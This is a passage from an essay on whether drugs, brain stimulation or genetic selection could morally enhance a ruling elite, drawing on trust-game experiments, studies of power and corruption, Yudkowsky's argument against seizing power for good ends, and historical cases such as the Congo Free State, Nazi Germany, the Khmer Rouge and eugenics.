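Researchers have tested oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and breastfeeding, more than any other candidate, usually with a trust game. In the game, an investor decides how much money to send to a stranger, the experimenter multiplies the amount, and the stranger can send some back or keep it all. In a famous 2005 experiment, Michael Kosfeld, Ernst Fehr and colleagues gave men a nasal spray before they played. Of the 29 investors on oxytocin, 13 sent everything they could, compared with 6 of the 29 on a placebo.

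This result has not held up well as a general claim. According to the review *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, six studies had failed to replicate it by 2015. *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* (Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues, 2015) reports two failed attempts to repeat a related finding, from a study that measured trust by how securely people closed an envelope containing confidential information about themselves.

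Fehr then worked on a much larger test. In *Oxytocin and Trust*, Declerck, Boone and colleagues gave 677 men in Germany and Belgium either oxytocin or salt water. They predicted that oxytocin would increase trust most among the men who had met their fellow players first, but it did not. Oxytocin did seem to increase trust among men who had not met their fellow players and had scored low on an earlier questionnaire about trusting others. But nobody had predicted this, and comparing enough subgroups will often turn up a pattern by chance.

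Two later studies conflict on whether the pattern is real. Kroll, Schruers and colleagues, in *Absence of a meaningful effect of intranasal oxytocin on trusting behavior*, tested 211 people and combined the results with those of 321 people from the previous study. Any effect was too small to interest most laboratories, and people's initial level of trust made no difference. The University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust* describes an experiment from August 2026 on 359 men with a low disposition to trust. The men on oxytocin sent about 15 per cent more money than those on the placebo.

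The 2026 experiment is better evidence about distrustful men, because the researchers recruited only such men and fixed their hypothesis in advance. But in the working-paper version, *Oxytocin increases trust in humans with a low disposition to trust*, Vogt, Bengart and colleagues (2025) found that the effect was no larger in the least trusting men than in those just below the cut-off. This is odd, because if the hormone works because men lack trust, one would expect the least trusting to respond most.

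Even a dependable increase in trust would do little to make an elite safer, because its members need to be trustworthy rather than trusting. In the 2005 experiment, the strangers who received the money sent back no more on oxytocin than on the placebo.

Oxytocin may also make people favour their own side. *Economic games and social neuroscience methods can help elucidate the psychology* summarises three experiments by Carsten De Dreu and colleagues in which people on oxytocin were more trusting and generous towards their own group but no more hostile to the other one. In another study, Dutch people liked the Dutch more after taking it. *Oxytocin has ‘tend-and-defend’ functionality in group conflict across social vertebrates* concludes that the hormone leaves feelings about outsiders largely unchanged. The evidence is mixed. *Oxytocin increases liking for a country's people and national flag*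 cites one experiment in which oxytocin increased empathy for outsiders in pain and another in which it increased cooperation with both groups. If the first set of results is right, oxytocin might make enhanced people kinder only to one another.

The effect may also vary between individuals. Dolan (2026), in *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men’s generosity depending on their childhood experiences*, reported that a dose increased donations among men who had suffered more adversity in childhood and reduced them among men with easier childhoods. Giving the hormone to a whole group could therefore make some members less generous.

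### Serotonin, brain stimulation and psychedelics

Serotonin drugs seem to affect how much people mind causing pain. Molly Crockett and colleagues, in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm in Moral Decision Making* (2015), offered volunteers money for electric shocks to either themselves or a stranger. On a placebo, people gave up about 35 pence per shock to spare themselves and 44 pence to spare the stranger. After a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that raises serotonin levels, the amounts were 60 and 73 pence.

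The stranger clearly benefited. But the price people put on their own pain rose by 71 per cent and the price they put on the stranger's by 66 per cent, so the drug seems to have made them dislike pain in general, not care more about others relative to themselves. The preference for sparing strangers is also fragile. *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, which used a similar task, found that the preference disappeared when people had to lose money to prevent a shock instead of giving up a gain, and that oxytocin restored it.

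In *Increasing Honesty in Humans with Noninvasive Brain Stimulation* (2017), Michel Maréchal and colleagues had 145 people roll dice in private and report the results, some of which paid money. People given sham stimulation cheated on about 37 per cent of the occasions when lying would have earned them money. A weak electric current over the right side of the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in self-control, reduced this to about 15 per cent.

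The effect on cheating was large and important, but it had two limits. The current made no difference to people who cheated at every opportunity, the people a government would most want to change. In a second experiment with 156 people, it reduced cheating that benefited the cheater but not cheating that benefited someone else, so it might not affect an official who lies for the good of the party.

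Researchers have debated psychedelics as a means of moral enhancement more than they have tested them. Gordon, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement*, ask whether moral progress made with technological help would be worth less than progress made without it, and *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* sets out a plan for reviewing the ethical arguments. In a direct test, Thomas Pokorny and colleagues gave 32 healthy people psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, and on another day a placebo (*Effect of Psilocybin on Empathy and Moral Decision-Making*, 2017). On psilocybin, participants felt more strongly for other people, but they were no better at working out what those people felt, and they made the same choices in moral dilemmas.

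### Genes

Persson and Savulescu argue that moral dispositions have a biological basis, partly because identical twins tend to resemble each other in their sense of fairness. Turning this evidence into something an embryo clinic could use is much harder. Varun Warrier and colleagues (2018) compared the DNA of 46,861 people with their scores on an empathy questionnaire and could not firmly link any genetic variant to empathy.

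Antisocial behaviour is somewhat easier to predict. Richard Karlsson Linnér and colleagues (2021) used data on about 1.5 million people to build a polygenic score for what psychologists call externalising, a tendency towards impulsive and rule-breaking behaviour. It explained about 10 per cent of the variation, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.32. The best of ten embryos would on average be about 1.54 standard deviations better than the batch's mean score, and the scores of siblings vary only about 0.71 times as much as those of unrelated people. The expected gain over an average embryo is therefore

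1.54 × 0.71 × 0.32 ≈ 0.35 standard deviations

This is about the same as the 5-point gain in IQ and is probably too high, because such scores usually predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers.

What the score measures also matters. The researchers built it from data on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), smoking, cannabis, problem drinking, willingness to take risks, age at first sex and number of sexual partners. A couple who chose the embryo with the lowest score might have a cautious, sober child who still grew up to be ruthless.

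### How much kindness is enough?

Most of these experiments rest on the assumption that more trust or empathy is better, but more trust can be closer to gullibility than virtue. *Trust Games and Beyond* describes a brain-scanning experiment in which investors learned partway through that half of their transfers had brought nothing back. Those on a placebo became less trusting, while those on oxytocin trusted as much as before. However, *Oxytocin Facilitates Social Learning by Promoting Conformity to Trusted Individuals* cites another study in which the hormone no longer increased trust after a betrayal.

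Empathy can make people unfair. Daniel Batson and colleagues, in *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (1995), told people about a seriously ill child named Sheri and let them move her up a waiting list, ahead of children who needed help more or had waited longer. Of those asked to stay objective, 33 per cent moved her up, compared with 73 per cent of those asked to imagine how she felt. This complicates the view of Persson and Savulescu, who take altruism and a sense of justice to be the core of morality, because a treatment that strengthened one could weaken the other.

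Obedience is riskier still, since its value depends entirely on who gives the orders. Douglas grants that even aggression may be the right response to seeing someone attack a stranger in the street, and Harris doubts that anyone could love other people properly without strongly hating those who torture them. People need the right amount of each emotion in the right situation, and a nasal spray cannot supply that.

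People also disagree about what the right amount would be. Douglas cites Heinrich Himmler, who thought morality required murdering the Jews and so might have regarded suppressing sympathy for them as an improvement. In 1969, the physiologist José Delgado hoped that brain implants would make people less cruel. Within months, other scientists proposed using brain stimulation to stop civil rights riots, and doctors later used it to try to "cure" homosexuality.

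Robert Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, argues that calling a change in feelings a moral enhancement already takes a side on what acting morally means. By the loose standard some advocates use, alcohol and ecstasy would also count as moral enhancements. Specker, Focquaert and colleagues (2014), in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, reviewed 85 articles and found that one of the main points in dispute was whether people could ever agree on the content of moral enhancement. Kudlek (2022), in *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, still found no consensus about any relevant aspect of moral enhancement.

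People disagree about what is moral, but it is easy to exaggerate how much. Almost everyone thinks a ruler should not torture prisoners for fun, and a treatment that reliably prevented this would be worth having even if it did nothing else.

### What existing treatments do

The best evidence of changed conduct outside the laboratory concerns drugs for ADHD. Paul Lichtenstein and colleagues, in *Medication for Attention Deficit–Hyperactivity Disorder and Criminality* (2012), followed 25,656 Swedish patients and compared each person's offending on and off medication. Men committed 32 per cent fewer crimes while on medication, and women 41 per cent fewer. In 2025, Le Zhang and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* that, among 148,581 Swedes with ADHD, those who started medication had a 13 per cent lower rate of first offences than those who did not, and a 25 per cent lower rate when repeat offences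 were also counted.

These drugs work mainly by improving attention and self-control, so they are a cognitive treatment with better conduct as a side effect. They therefore support Harris's argument at least as well as his opponents'.

Persson and Savulescu's example is hormonal treatment that lowers the sex drive of paedophiles, which they think reasoning could not match. Valdemar Landgren and colleagues (2020) randomly gave 52 Swedish men with paedophilic disorder a placebo or a single dose of degarelix, which stops the body from producing testosterone. Within two weeks, a score for their risk of abusing a child had fallen from 7.4 to 4.4 in the treated group and from 7.8 to 6.6 in the placebo group. The trial was too small and short to show whether the treated men committed fewer offences, and two of them went into hospital with suicidal thoughts.

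In both cases, doctors were treating a disorder in people who had a particular difficulty controlling themselves. Members of an enhanced elite would presumably already have excellent self-control, and the danger would be how they used it. Most of the evidence on healthy people comes from single doses or sessions, with small sums of money at stake. Nobody has shown that a drug, an implant or a genetic change makes healthy people treat others better for even a year, and an enhanced elite might hold power for the rest of their lives.

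## Does power corrupt people, or attract the corrupt?

An enhanced elite would matter mainly because of its power, and many people expect power to corrupt its members, however good they are at first. The historian Lord Acton famously wrote in April 1887: "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely." The sentence comes from a letter in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, in which Acton complained that a fellow historian, Mandell Creighton, had judged the medieval popes too gently. Creighton wanted historians to give people in authority the benefit of the doubt, but Acton thought historians should presume against the powerful, and more strongly the more power they had, because historians have to judge the people whom courts cannot.

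In the next, less well-known sentence of the letter, Acton wrote that "great men are almost always bad men", even when they have only influence, and that authority makes them worse. If they are bad before they have authority, authority can't be the whole explanation.

Powerful people might behave badly for at least three reasons. Power may make decent people worse. It may let people do bad things they would always have done if they could. Or people who are already worse may be more likely to seek power and get it.

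A government planning an enhanced elite would want to know which of these is true. If power attracts corrupt people, the government could turn away volunteers and choose members by lot. If power reveals character, it could give candidates a little power and watch what they do. If power changes people, even well-chosen members may become corrupt, and the government would need to limit what the elite can do.

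Researchers cannot separate these explanations by observing real rulers, because rulers have usually both sought power and held it for years. They have to assign power at random to rule out selection. They also have to offer the same person the same temptation before and after that person gains power, and see whether the response differs, to tell whether power changes people or reveals what they were already like. To find out what kind of people get power, they have to measure people's characters before they have any, then see who gains it.

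### Giving students power at random

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, ran two experiments at a Swiss business school that assigned power at random. The first involved 478 students, 162 of them leaders. Each leader decided anonymously how much everyone in a small group would be paid. A leader with one follower could accept the default (220 points for the leader, 190 for the follower), give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take an extra 50 points and make the follower lose 60. Some leaders had three followers instead of one. Some had a fourth option, which gave them an extra 150 points and took 180 in total from their followers.

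About 39 per cent of leaders with one follower and three options made a selfish choice. The figure was 61 per cent with three followers, 59 per cent with a fourth option, and 78 per cent with both.

The second experiment tested whether leaders would break a rule they had endorsed. Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked the students what a responsible leader should do. About 81 per cent chose the default, 16 per cent the generous option and 3 per cent the selfish one, and the researchers announced the result to everyone. Then 168 leaders, each starting with one follower, made fifteen decisions each in three stages of five. A randomly chosen 72 of them got two more followers in the second stage and the very selfish fourth option in the third.

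Among the leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option, 19 per cent of those with extra power avoided it throughout the last two stages, compared with 47 per cent of those with a single follower. Extra power made a large difference, but more than half of the leaders without it also broke their own rule.

These results rule out selection, since nobody sought the job. They are much weaker evidence that power changed anyone. Bendahan and colleagues assume that leaders weigh the money they gain against a psychological cost for every point they take beyond the social norm:

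satisfaction = points gained − (cost per point × points beyond the norm)

On this model, a leader who refuses 50 extra points should also refuse 150, unless power has reduced the discomfort of taking each point. But suppose that each point taken causes discomfort worth 0.4 points, and that breaking the norm at all adds a fixed discomfort worth 60 points. Taking 50 points then gives 50 − 20 − 60 = −30, so the leader refuses. Taking 150 gives 150 − 60 − 60 = 30, so the same leader accepts. A larger bribe can therefore change the leader's decision without any change in character.

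The effect of extra followers has a similar problem. When the leader chose selfishly, the followers lost 60 points in total, so a single follower lost 60 but three lost only 20 each. A leader who dislikes hurting any one person badly would find it easier to be selfish with three followers. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that politicians who raid the treasury also do very little harm to each taxpayer. This is a fair defence of the design, but it also suggests, a little alarmingly, that ordinary people might become more willing to exploit others as the number of victims grows, even if power hasn't changed them.

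In the second experiment, most of the deterioration came with the fourth option, which offered a bigger bribe. The estimated chance that a leader with growing power would choose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20 per cent to 25 per cent when the extra followers arrived, which could be due to chance. It then rose to 39 per cent when the fourth option appeared. Among the other leaders it stayed at about 14 per cent. Bendahan and colleagues propose a better test, in which a leader gains followers and options elsewhere while the choices affecting one original follower stay the same. If the leader then treated that follower worse, it would be hard to avoid concluding that power had changed the leader.

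### Honesty and testosterone

Several weeks before the second experiment, the students had filled in a personality questionnaire that measured honesty. More honest leaders made fewer selfish choices at the start, but honesty did not significantly reduce the effect of extra power. With only 168 leaders, the experiment could have missed a modest reduction. If the result is right, an elite chosen for honesty would start out less selfish but would still become more selfish as it gained power.

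Other evidence is more hopeful. Bendahan and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Katherine DeCelles and others, which found that power made people more self-interested if they had a weak moral identity, meaning that being moral was not central to how they saw themselves. *Out of Control* cites a similar finding by Barbara Wisse and Diana Rus, in which powerful people behaved worse when thinking about themselves as individuals than when thinking about their relationships with others. Both results suggest that the effect of power depends on a person's existing character or frame of mind.

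Bendahan and colleagues also measured testosterone in the students' saliva. Extra power increased selfish choices more than twice as much among leaders with high testosterone as among those with low. If this result were reliable, a government could screen candidates with a cheap test. But the researchers did not assign testosterone at random, so something else about those leaders could explain the difference.

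Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*, did assign testosterone at random. They gave 1,000 men either a testosterone gel or a placebo and had them play several games for money. In one game, each man decided how much of $10 to give to someone who had no say. The men on testosterone gave 4 cents less on average than those on the placebo, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 30 cents less to 22 cents more. The researchers had made nine predictions about generosity, trust, risk and competition, and found no evidence for any of them.

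Single-dose experiments are weak evidence about the effects of a lifetime of high testosterone. In *No evidence for an association of testosterone and cortisol hair concentrations*, Massaccesi, Johnson-Ferguson and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing those effects by measuring testosterone in hair, which reflects about three months of exposure. Among 1,002 young adults in Zurich, hair testosterone had no significant relationship with giving in a similar game.

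Neither group of researchers varied how much power people had, so neither tested the combination of power and testosterone that worried Bendahan and colleagues. But if testosterone made people care less about those at their mercy, these much larger samples should probably have shown some sign of it. They did not, so testosterone would be a poor way to screen an elite.

### What hundreds of studies add up to

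The most influential psychological theory of power comes from Dacher Keltner and colleagues, who argued in 2003 that power makes people pursue rewards, feel good and act with less inhibition, while powerlessness makes them look out for threats and hold back. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025) pools 432 manuscripts covering 269,534 participants and finds good support for the theory. Feelings explain more of the link between power and behaviour than thinking does, and power increases boldness more than powerlessness increases caution.

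*Why power makes people bolder*, from the W. P. Carey School of Business, describes research that links power to helping others and speaking up, but also to aggression, rash decisions and sexual harassment. The lead author, Tyler Sabey, compares power to caffeine because it strengthens whatever "would normally be there".

If power strengthens both kinds of behaviour, its average effect on kindness could be small. Zhu, He and Sun (2024) found roughly this in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*. "State power" here means a temporary feeling of power, which researchers usually create by giving people a role or having them remember a time when they were in charge. Across 48 papers and 14,871 people, it had no significant overall effect on helping, sharing, donating or cooperating. Experiments on other outcomes sometimes find no effect either. For example, the experiments in *When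 those who know do share* found little sign that power makes people withhold useful information from their group.

An average effect of zero would not make power safe, because the number of very unkind people could rise while the average stayed the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that power leaves a group's average kindness unchanged but makes the standard deviation one and a half times as large. The share of people more than two of the original standard deviations below the average then rises from 2.3 to about 9 per cent. In an elite of two hundred, that is about 18 very unkind people instead of four or five.

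Zhu and colleagues also found that power increased kindness by about 0.75 standard deviations when other people could see the behaviour. When they could not, power seemed to reduce kindness by about 0.37, although the interval around that estimate narrowly includes zero. Powerful people may care more about their reputations than about the people they help. The exact sizes are uncertain, because these figures rest on only 10 and 13 results, and some entries in the published list of studies pair a negative effect with an entirely positive confidence interval. But if the pattern is real, it is a reason to worry about an elite whose actions nobody else could follow.

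Culture may matter too. Cai, Guinote and Kou (2023) ran four studies, including one on taking bribes and one comparing Britain with China. Power was associated with more corruption among people with individualist values, but with less among people with collectivist values, who put more weight on their obligations to a group. The studies had 447 participants in total, so this evidence is suggestive at best, and Zhu and colleagues found no significant difference between Eastern and Western samples, though they studied kindness, not corruption. Members of a collectivist elite might also feel obligated mainly to one another.

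### Who gets power?

The best evidence on whether nasty people gain more power comes from Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative)*. In two studies, of 457 and 214 people, they compared personality tests taken by students at American universities with how much power the same people had at work about 14 years later. In both, selfish and manipulative people had gained no more power than generous ones. Outgoing, assertive people had gained more, with a standardised coefficient of about 0.25, compared with at most 0.05 for disagreeableness.

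The disagreeable people intimidated their colleagues, which helped them, but they were also less generous and had worse relationships at work, which held them back about as much. So bad people seem neither more nor less likely to get ahead in an office.

This result may depend on colleagues being able to withhold their help. Someone who seizes power with an army, or with abilities nobody else can match, has much less need to be liked. The people in these studies also worked in ordinary organisations, and national leaders could be selected very differently.

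The evidence on the dark triad is mixed. *Is the dark triad always detrimental to firm performance* cites research in which narcissistic employees were more likely to become leaders, and others then rated them as more effective. *Whither dominance*, an evolutionary review, reports that narcissists' popularity grows at first and later declines, and that Machiavellianism has no notable relationship with leadership. *Climbing the Dark Ladder* suggests one way to reconcile these findings with the results on office life. It describes each dark trait as having a bold, outgoing part and an antagonistic part. Narcissists may rise because they are outgoing, and bring their antagonism with them.

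Extraversion might itself be a slight concern. In the second Swiss experiment, more extraverted leaders became more selfish over time. Bendahan and colleagues had not predicted this and hesitate to interpret it. In a further check, they found no significant evidence that extraversion, sex, age or selfishness changed the effect of power.

How people get power may matter as much as what they are like. *Cheating at the Top* reports that a dominant personality explains dishonesty more consistently than holding power does. It argues that the link between power and dishonesty should be strongest where people compete for power or put themselves forward, and weaker where they take turns. The method of enhancement therefore matters, because adults who volunteer for a brain implant that will put them far above everyone else have put themselves forward, while a child whose parents chose the embryo has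 not. The parents, however, may have been ambitious for the child.

Followers sometimes choose selfish leaders on purpose. In an experiment in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, people elected representatives to play a cooperation game for them. After the first game, the representatives who won re-election had contributed significantly less than those who lost. Players who had made selfish election pledges mostly voted for other selfish players, and fair players mostly voted for fair ones. A country that wanted its enhanced citizens to win contests against other countries might likewise choose ruthless people for the job.

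### From a student game to a state

Leaders in the first Swiss experiment had power for a few minutes and went home with about $16. They could not imprison anyone, and nobody flattered them, plotted against them or depended on them for a career. If power corrupts people slowly, by surrounding them with those who agree with them, laboratory experiments will miss most of the effect.

The laboratory setting could also exaggerate how much power corrupts. Leaders made their choices anonymously and faced no punishment, whereas most real leaders have to consider whether they will get caught. Players may also treat money in a game less seriously than other people's wages or lives, and many people who would take a few extra dollars from a stranger in an experiment would never take a bribe.

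Close elections allow a more realistic test. Luck largely decides who wins them, so winners and losers should be similar kinds of people, and any later difference in their wealth is mostly due to holding office. *The Private Gains from Political Office* (Bastos, 2025) used official declarations of wealth to compare Brazilian mayors who had narrowly won with the runners-up. It found only modest evidence that the average mayor gained privately from office, but in towns with weak institutions the gain was 7.5 to 10.5 percentage points a year. How much mayors gained therefore depended heavily on whether institutions constrained them.

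This still leaves open whether office changed the mayors or only gave them an opportunity, and honest officials can also grow richer for innocent reasons. But the practical lesson is much the same either way. An elite so much cleverer than its auditors that they could not follow its accounts would have the same opportunity to enrich itself as a mayor in a badly governed town, and it could take far more.

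### Why might power corrupt sincere people?

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI offered an evolutionary explanation that combines parts of all three accounts. Ancestors who used power to take more mates and give their children more food would have left more descendants. But nobody gains followers by promising to do this, and people are imperfect liars. A man who believed that the current chief was corrupt and that the tribe needed a new one would have been more convincing than one who only pretended to. Evolution could have favoured people who sincerely want reform while they are out of power, but enjoy power once they have it.

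On this account, the reformer is sincere. He takes extra privileges because he now thinks he deserves them, and holds on to power because he now thinks the tribe needs him. The disposition was always there, but neither he nor anyone questioning him could have detected it beforehand. If Yudkowsky is right, interviewing candidates for an elite about their motives would be nearly useless, because the dangerous ones would answer sincerely.

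Yudkowsky thought the temptation could be resisted. He recalled writing about how a reporter had treated him unfairly, and feeling a rush of pleasure when he realised that he could tell only his own side and nobody would challenge him. He recognised the feeling and waited for it to pass. This is one man's report about a very small amount of power, but it suggests that knowing about the temptation might help people resist it.

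An obvious objection is that this is a just-so story, an untested explanation that fits the facts. Yudkowsky more or less accepted the label. The Swiss experiment gives his account little special support. The students said what a responsible leader should do and then did something else, as his account would predict, but people also behave that way when money tempts them.

A more specific objection is that hunter-gatherer bands, in which humans spent most of their evolutionary history, tend not to have chiefs. Adult men in these bands keep one another from becoming too dominant, so there would have been few chances to overthrow a ruler and take his place. Yudkowsky took this objection more seriously. It probably doesn't refute his account, because bands would not need to restrain would-be chiefs if nobody wanted to be one, and smaller advantages, such as a larger share of the meat, could have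 rewarded the same disposition. But the restraint works because no member of a band is strong or clever enough to defeat all the others together, whereas an enhanced elite might be able to defeat everyone else.

One of Yudkowsky's readers raised a different objection, that some revolutionaries' ideals were harmful all along. A man who already believes that his cause justifies killing its opponents can act on that belief once he has an army, without power corrupting him first. An ideology that permits any means may also help its followers win power, since they can do things that more scrupulous rivals will not. For people like this, revelation and selection explain what happens without any evolved tendency to become corrupt once in power.

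### The argument against seizing power for good ends

In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky argued that if evolution has given people brains that make seizing power look righteous, then that appearance is weak evidence that seizing power is right. He compared having such a brain to running on "corrupted hardware", a faulty computer that cannot be trusted to report its own faults.

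Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that seizing power would truly benefit everyone in 1 of every 100 situations where somebody considers it. Suppose too that people recognise 95 per cent of these cases, but wrongly see a benefit in 30 per cent of the others. The chance that a seizure which seems beneficial really would be is then

(0.01 × 0.95) ÷ (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.30) ≈ 3 per cent

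So a person could feel quite sure and still be wrong 97 times out of 100. Yudkowsky therefore recommended a flat rule against cheating to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when it would benefit the tribe. He deliberately did not write "even when it seems to", because people would reply that in their case it really would.

He still thought that actions are right or wrong because of their consequences. But he claimed that people who know their judgement is biased will get better consequences by following the rule than by judging each case. He limited the argument to humans because he thought a well-designed machine would not have this bias.

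Enhancement might weaken the argument if it made people better at spotting false cases. If the 30 per cent in the example fell to 1 per cent, the chance that a seemingly beneficial takeover of the world really was beneficial would rise to about 49 per cent, which is still only roughly even odds. Raising intelligence also would not necessarily remove the disposition to enjoy power, and a cleverer person may produce better arguments for giving in to it.

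The rule also forbids the rare seizure of power that would have prevented something worse. Another reader asked why a decent person should leave power to somebody who would probably abuse it more. Sometimes nobody needs to have that power, but sometimes a rival really is about to take it. Yudkowsky accepted that taking power might, in theory, be a person's only ethical choice, but said he would need a great deal of convincing. An enhanced group that believed its rivals were about to build a dangerous machine would probably think it had met that standard, and less intelligent people would find it hard to tell whether it had.

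## What does history show about elites with unchecked power?

Much of the fear of an enhanced elite comes from what some past elites did with their power. Unlike the students in the Swiss experiments, these elites had power over millions of people for years. None of them was biologically enhanced, but several had much better weapons or schooling than their victims, or believed they had better heredity, and the victims could do little to stop them.

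### The Congo Free State

King Leopold II of Belgium personally ruled the Congo Free State, a territory roughly eighty times the size of Belgium, from 1885 to 1908 without ever going there. According to Origins' *1885*, a history article from Ohio State University, his agents first entered the region under the guise of scientific exploration, and his state later attacked Arab Swahili traders in the name of ending slavery.

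The killing was closely tied to the state's need for money. *Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo* (Roes, 2010) explains that the state had little capital beyond what Leopold put in, and that he wanted local taxes to pay for his imperial projects. In 1891 the state claimed all "vacant" land, which included most of the forests where wild rubber grew. It then treated forced labour as a tax, on the theory that Africans should bear the cost of their own civilisation.

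Roes quotes a description of this system in the territory of one company, Abir. Each man owed four kilos of dry rubber a fortnight. Armed sentries lived in the villages and flogged, imprisoned or shot men who fell behind. Each post had about eighty men with modern rifles, and a river steamer could bring a larger force within a few days. By the turn of the century, the state's deficits had become surpluses.

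Leopold was greedy, but Roes thinks historians have paid too much attention to his character. Officials in Brussels constantly pressed their agents for more rubber and rewarded them for getting it, while distance left the agents free to choose their methods. When a decree of 1903 limited forced labour to 40 hours a month, officials also made clear that revenue should keep rising. *The Crime of the Congo* (2023) likewise concludes that the system tended towards atrocity, whether or not anyone intended it. An enhanced elite with much better motives than Leopold's could make the same mistake if it set targets for agents it never met and didn't ask about their methods.

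Nobody knows how many people died, because the first census was not taken until 1924. In *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998), Adam Hochschild estimated that the population fell by about 10 million, or half. The demographer Jean-Paul Sanderson later estimated a fall of between one and five million and thought the lower end more plausible. Disease probably killed far more people than soldiers did, but hunger, exhaustion and forced movement made the epidemics worse. A lower birth rate also accounted for part of the fall.

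Leopold's power had limits. Roes describes mutinies by the king's African soldiers and armed resistance that kept sizeable regions out of his control. The decisive pressure came from abroad. Casement, a British consul, investigated the abuses in 1903. His *Correspondence and Report from His Majesty's Consul at Boma* (1904) caused a public outcry, and a commission upheld his findings the next year. Belgium took the colony from Leopold in 1908 and put it under parliamentary control, although forced rubber collection continued in some districts.

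### Intelligence tests at Nuremberg

Nazi Germany provides more direct evidence about intelligence than Leopold's agents, who were not chosen for theirs. An American prison psychologist tested 21 of the surviving Nazi leaders before their trial at Nuremberg. The Vintage News (2016) identifies the test as a German adaptation of the Wechsler-Bellevue, then one of the most widely used IQ tests. The scores listed by the website Famous Trials range from 106 to 143 and average 128, a level that only about 2 per cent of the population reached.

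These scores show that very intelligent people can help to run a genocide, which is a clear human example of the orthogonality thesis. They do not show that Nazism appealed especially to clever people, because admirals, bankers and cabinet ministers would probably do well on such a test in any country.

The verdicts offer slightly better evidence that intelligence makes people more ethical. The eleven men sentenced to death had an average IQ of 126, the seven sent to prison averaged 128, and the three acquitted averaged 136. Research on crime would predict this pattern. But three acquittals are very few, and cleverer defendants may have left less evidence of their involvement. One of the men hanged, Arthur Seyss-Inquart, had the second-highest score, 141. He had run the occupied Netherlands while most Dutch Jews were murdered.

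Education did not restrain people with power any more than intelligence did. On 20 January 1942, fifteen senior officials met at a villa in the Berlin suburb of Wannsee to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews, which had already begun. More than half of them had doctorates, mostly in law. They spent much of the meeting on how to classify people with one or two Jewish grandparents, and legal training was useful for this. Historians estimate that the Nazis murdered between about 5.1 million and about 6 million Jews.

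The Nazi leaders justified this with a theory in which Germans were defending themselves against a racial enemy. Several later explained their part in more ordinary terms. Alfred Jodl, the army's chief of operations, said that a soldier had to obey orders. Walther Funk, the economics minister, said he should have resigned in 1938, when he saw Jews being robbed, which suggests he knew at the time that it was wrong.

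### The Khmer Rouge

The leaders of the Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled Cambodia from April 1975 to January 1979, met as students in Paris. Pol Pot went there on a scholarship to study radio electronics but lost the scholarship after failing his exams. Khieu Samphan, later the head of state, earned a doctorate in economics. Several future leaders belonged to a circle of Cambodian students who read Marx and Stalin together.

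Once in power, the leaders of the Khmer Rouge wanted to immediately build a self-sufficient peasant society without exploitation or foreign influence. They emptied the cities within days, abolished money, closed the schools and drove people to work on collective farms. They killed many teachers, doctors and officials, as well as members of ethnic minorities. Executions, starvation and disease contributed to an estimated death toll of about 1.2 million to 2.2 million in a population of nearly eight million.

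Since Pol Pot failed his exams, this case is better evidence about education than about high intelligence. Studying abroad introduced these men to a theory that could justify enormous suffering, and gave them the confidence to apply it to people who had never heard of it. Hou Yuon, another economist in the group, apparently objected to emptying the cities, and he disappeared in 1975.

Pol Pot also feared his own subordinates. In 1978 his forces attacked the party's eastern branch, which he suspected of sympathy with Vietnam, and killed a great many of its members and the people they governed. Some survivors fled to Vietnam and returned with the Vietnamese army, which overthrew him.

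### Deciding who was unfit

Eugenics, the movement to improve human heredity by controlling who had children, is the closest precedent for an enhanced elite. Its supporters claimed the right to decide for other people because they believed they themselves came from better stock. Many were professors, doctors and social reformers who sincerely hoped to reduce suffering.

Indiana passed the first sterilisation law in 1907. Twenty years later, in *Buck v. Bell*, the US Supreme Court voted eight to one to let Virginia sterilise a young woman named Carrie Buck. The state had classed her, her mother and her baby as feeble-minded, and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". The baby later made her school's honour roll. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people, about a third of them in California.

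The Nazi sterilisation law of 1933 closely resembled a model law by an American, Harry Laughlin. Special courts, each with a judge and two doctors, approved the sterilisation of 300,000 to 400,000 people. In 1939 the regime began murdering disabled patients, and by 1945 it had killed between 200,000 and 300,000. Sweden, a democracy with a growing welfare state, sterilised about 63,000 people between 1935 and 1975. Historians disagree about how many of them freely consented.

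Democracies also sterilised people against their will. Sweden and the United States had elections, courts and a free press, but these did little to protect people in institutions, who often could not vote or leave and whose cooperation nobody needed. Eugenics was also fashionable among educated people in Britain, but the House of Commons rejected a sterilisation bill in 1931 by 167 votes to 89. Labour members attacked it as a measure against the working class, which by then had the vote.

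### Soldiers who took over the state

A government might hope to avoid all this by creating an elite that is loyal from the start. The sultans of medieval Egypt tried something similar. They bought boys, mostly Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea, and raised them as soldiers known as Mamluks. The boys had no relatives in Egypt and owed their training, freedom and careers to the man who had bought them, so they should have been especially dependable.

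Sultan al-Salih Ayyub built up a regiment of Mamluks, which helped to defeat a French crusade after his death in 1249. But his son Turanshah began giving the best posts to his own followers. In May 1250 the Mamluks killed him, and they and their successors ruled Egypt until 1517.

The training had made the soldiers loyal to al-Salih, but that loyalty did not pass to his heir, who had become a threat to everything they had gained. A government that enhanced people to be loyal would have to specify to whom or to what, and its choice would have to be right even in circumstances nobody had foreseen, such as a disputed election.

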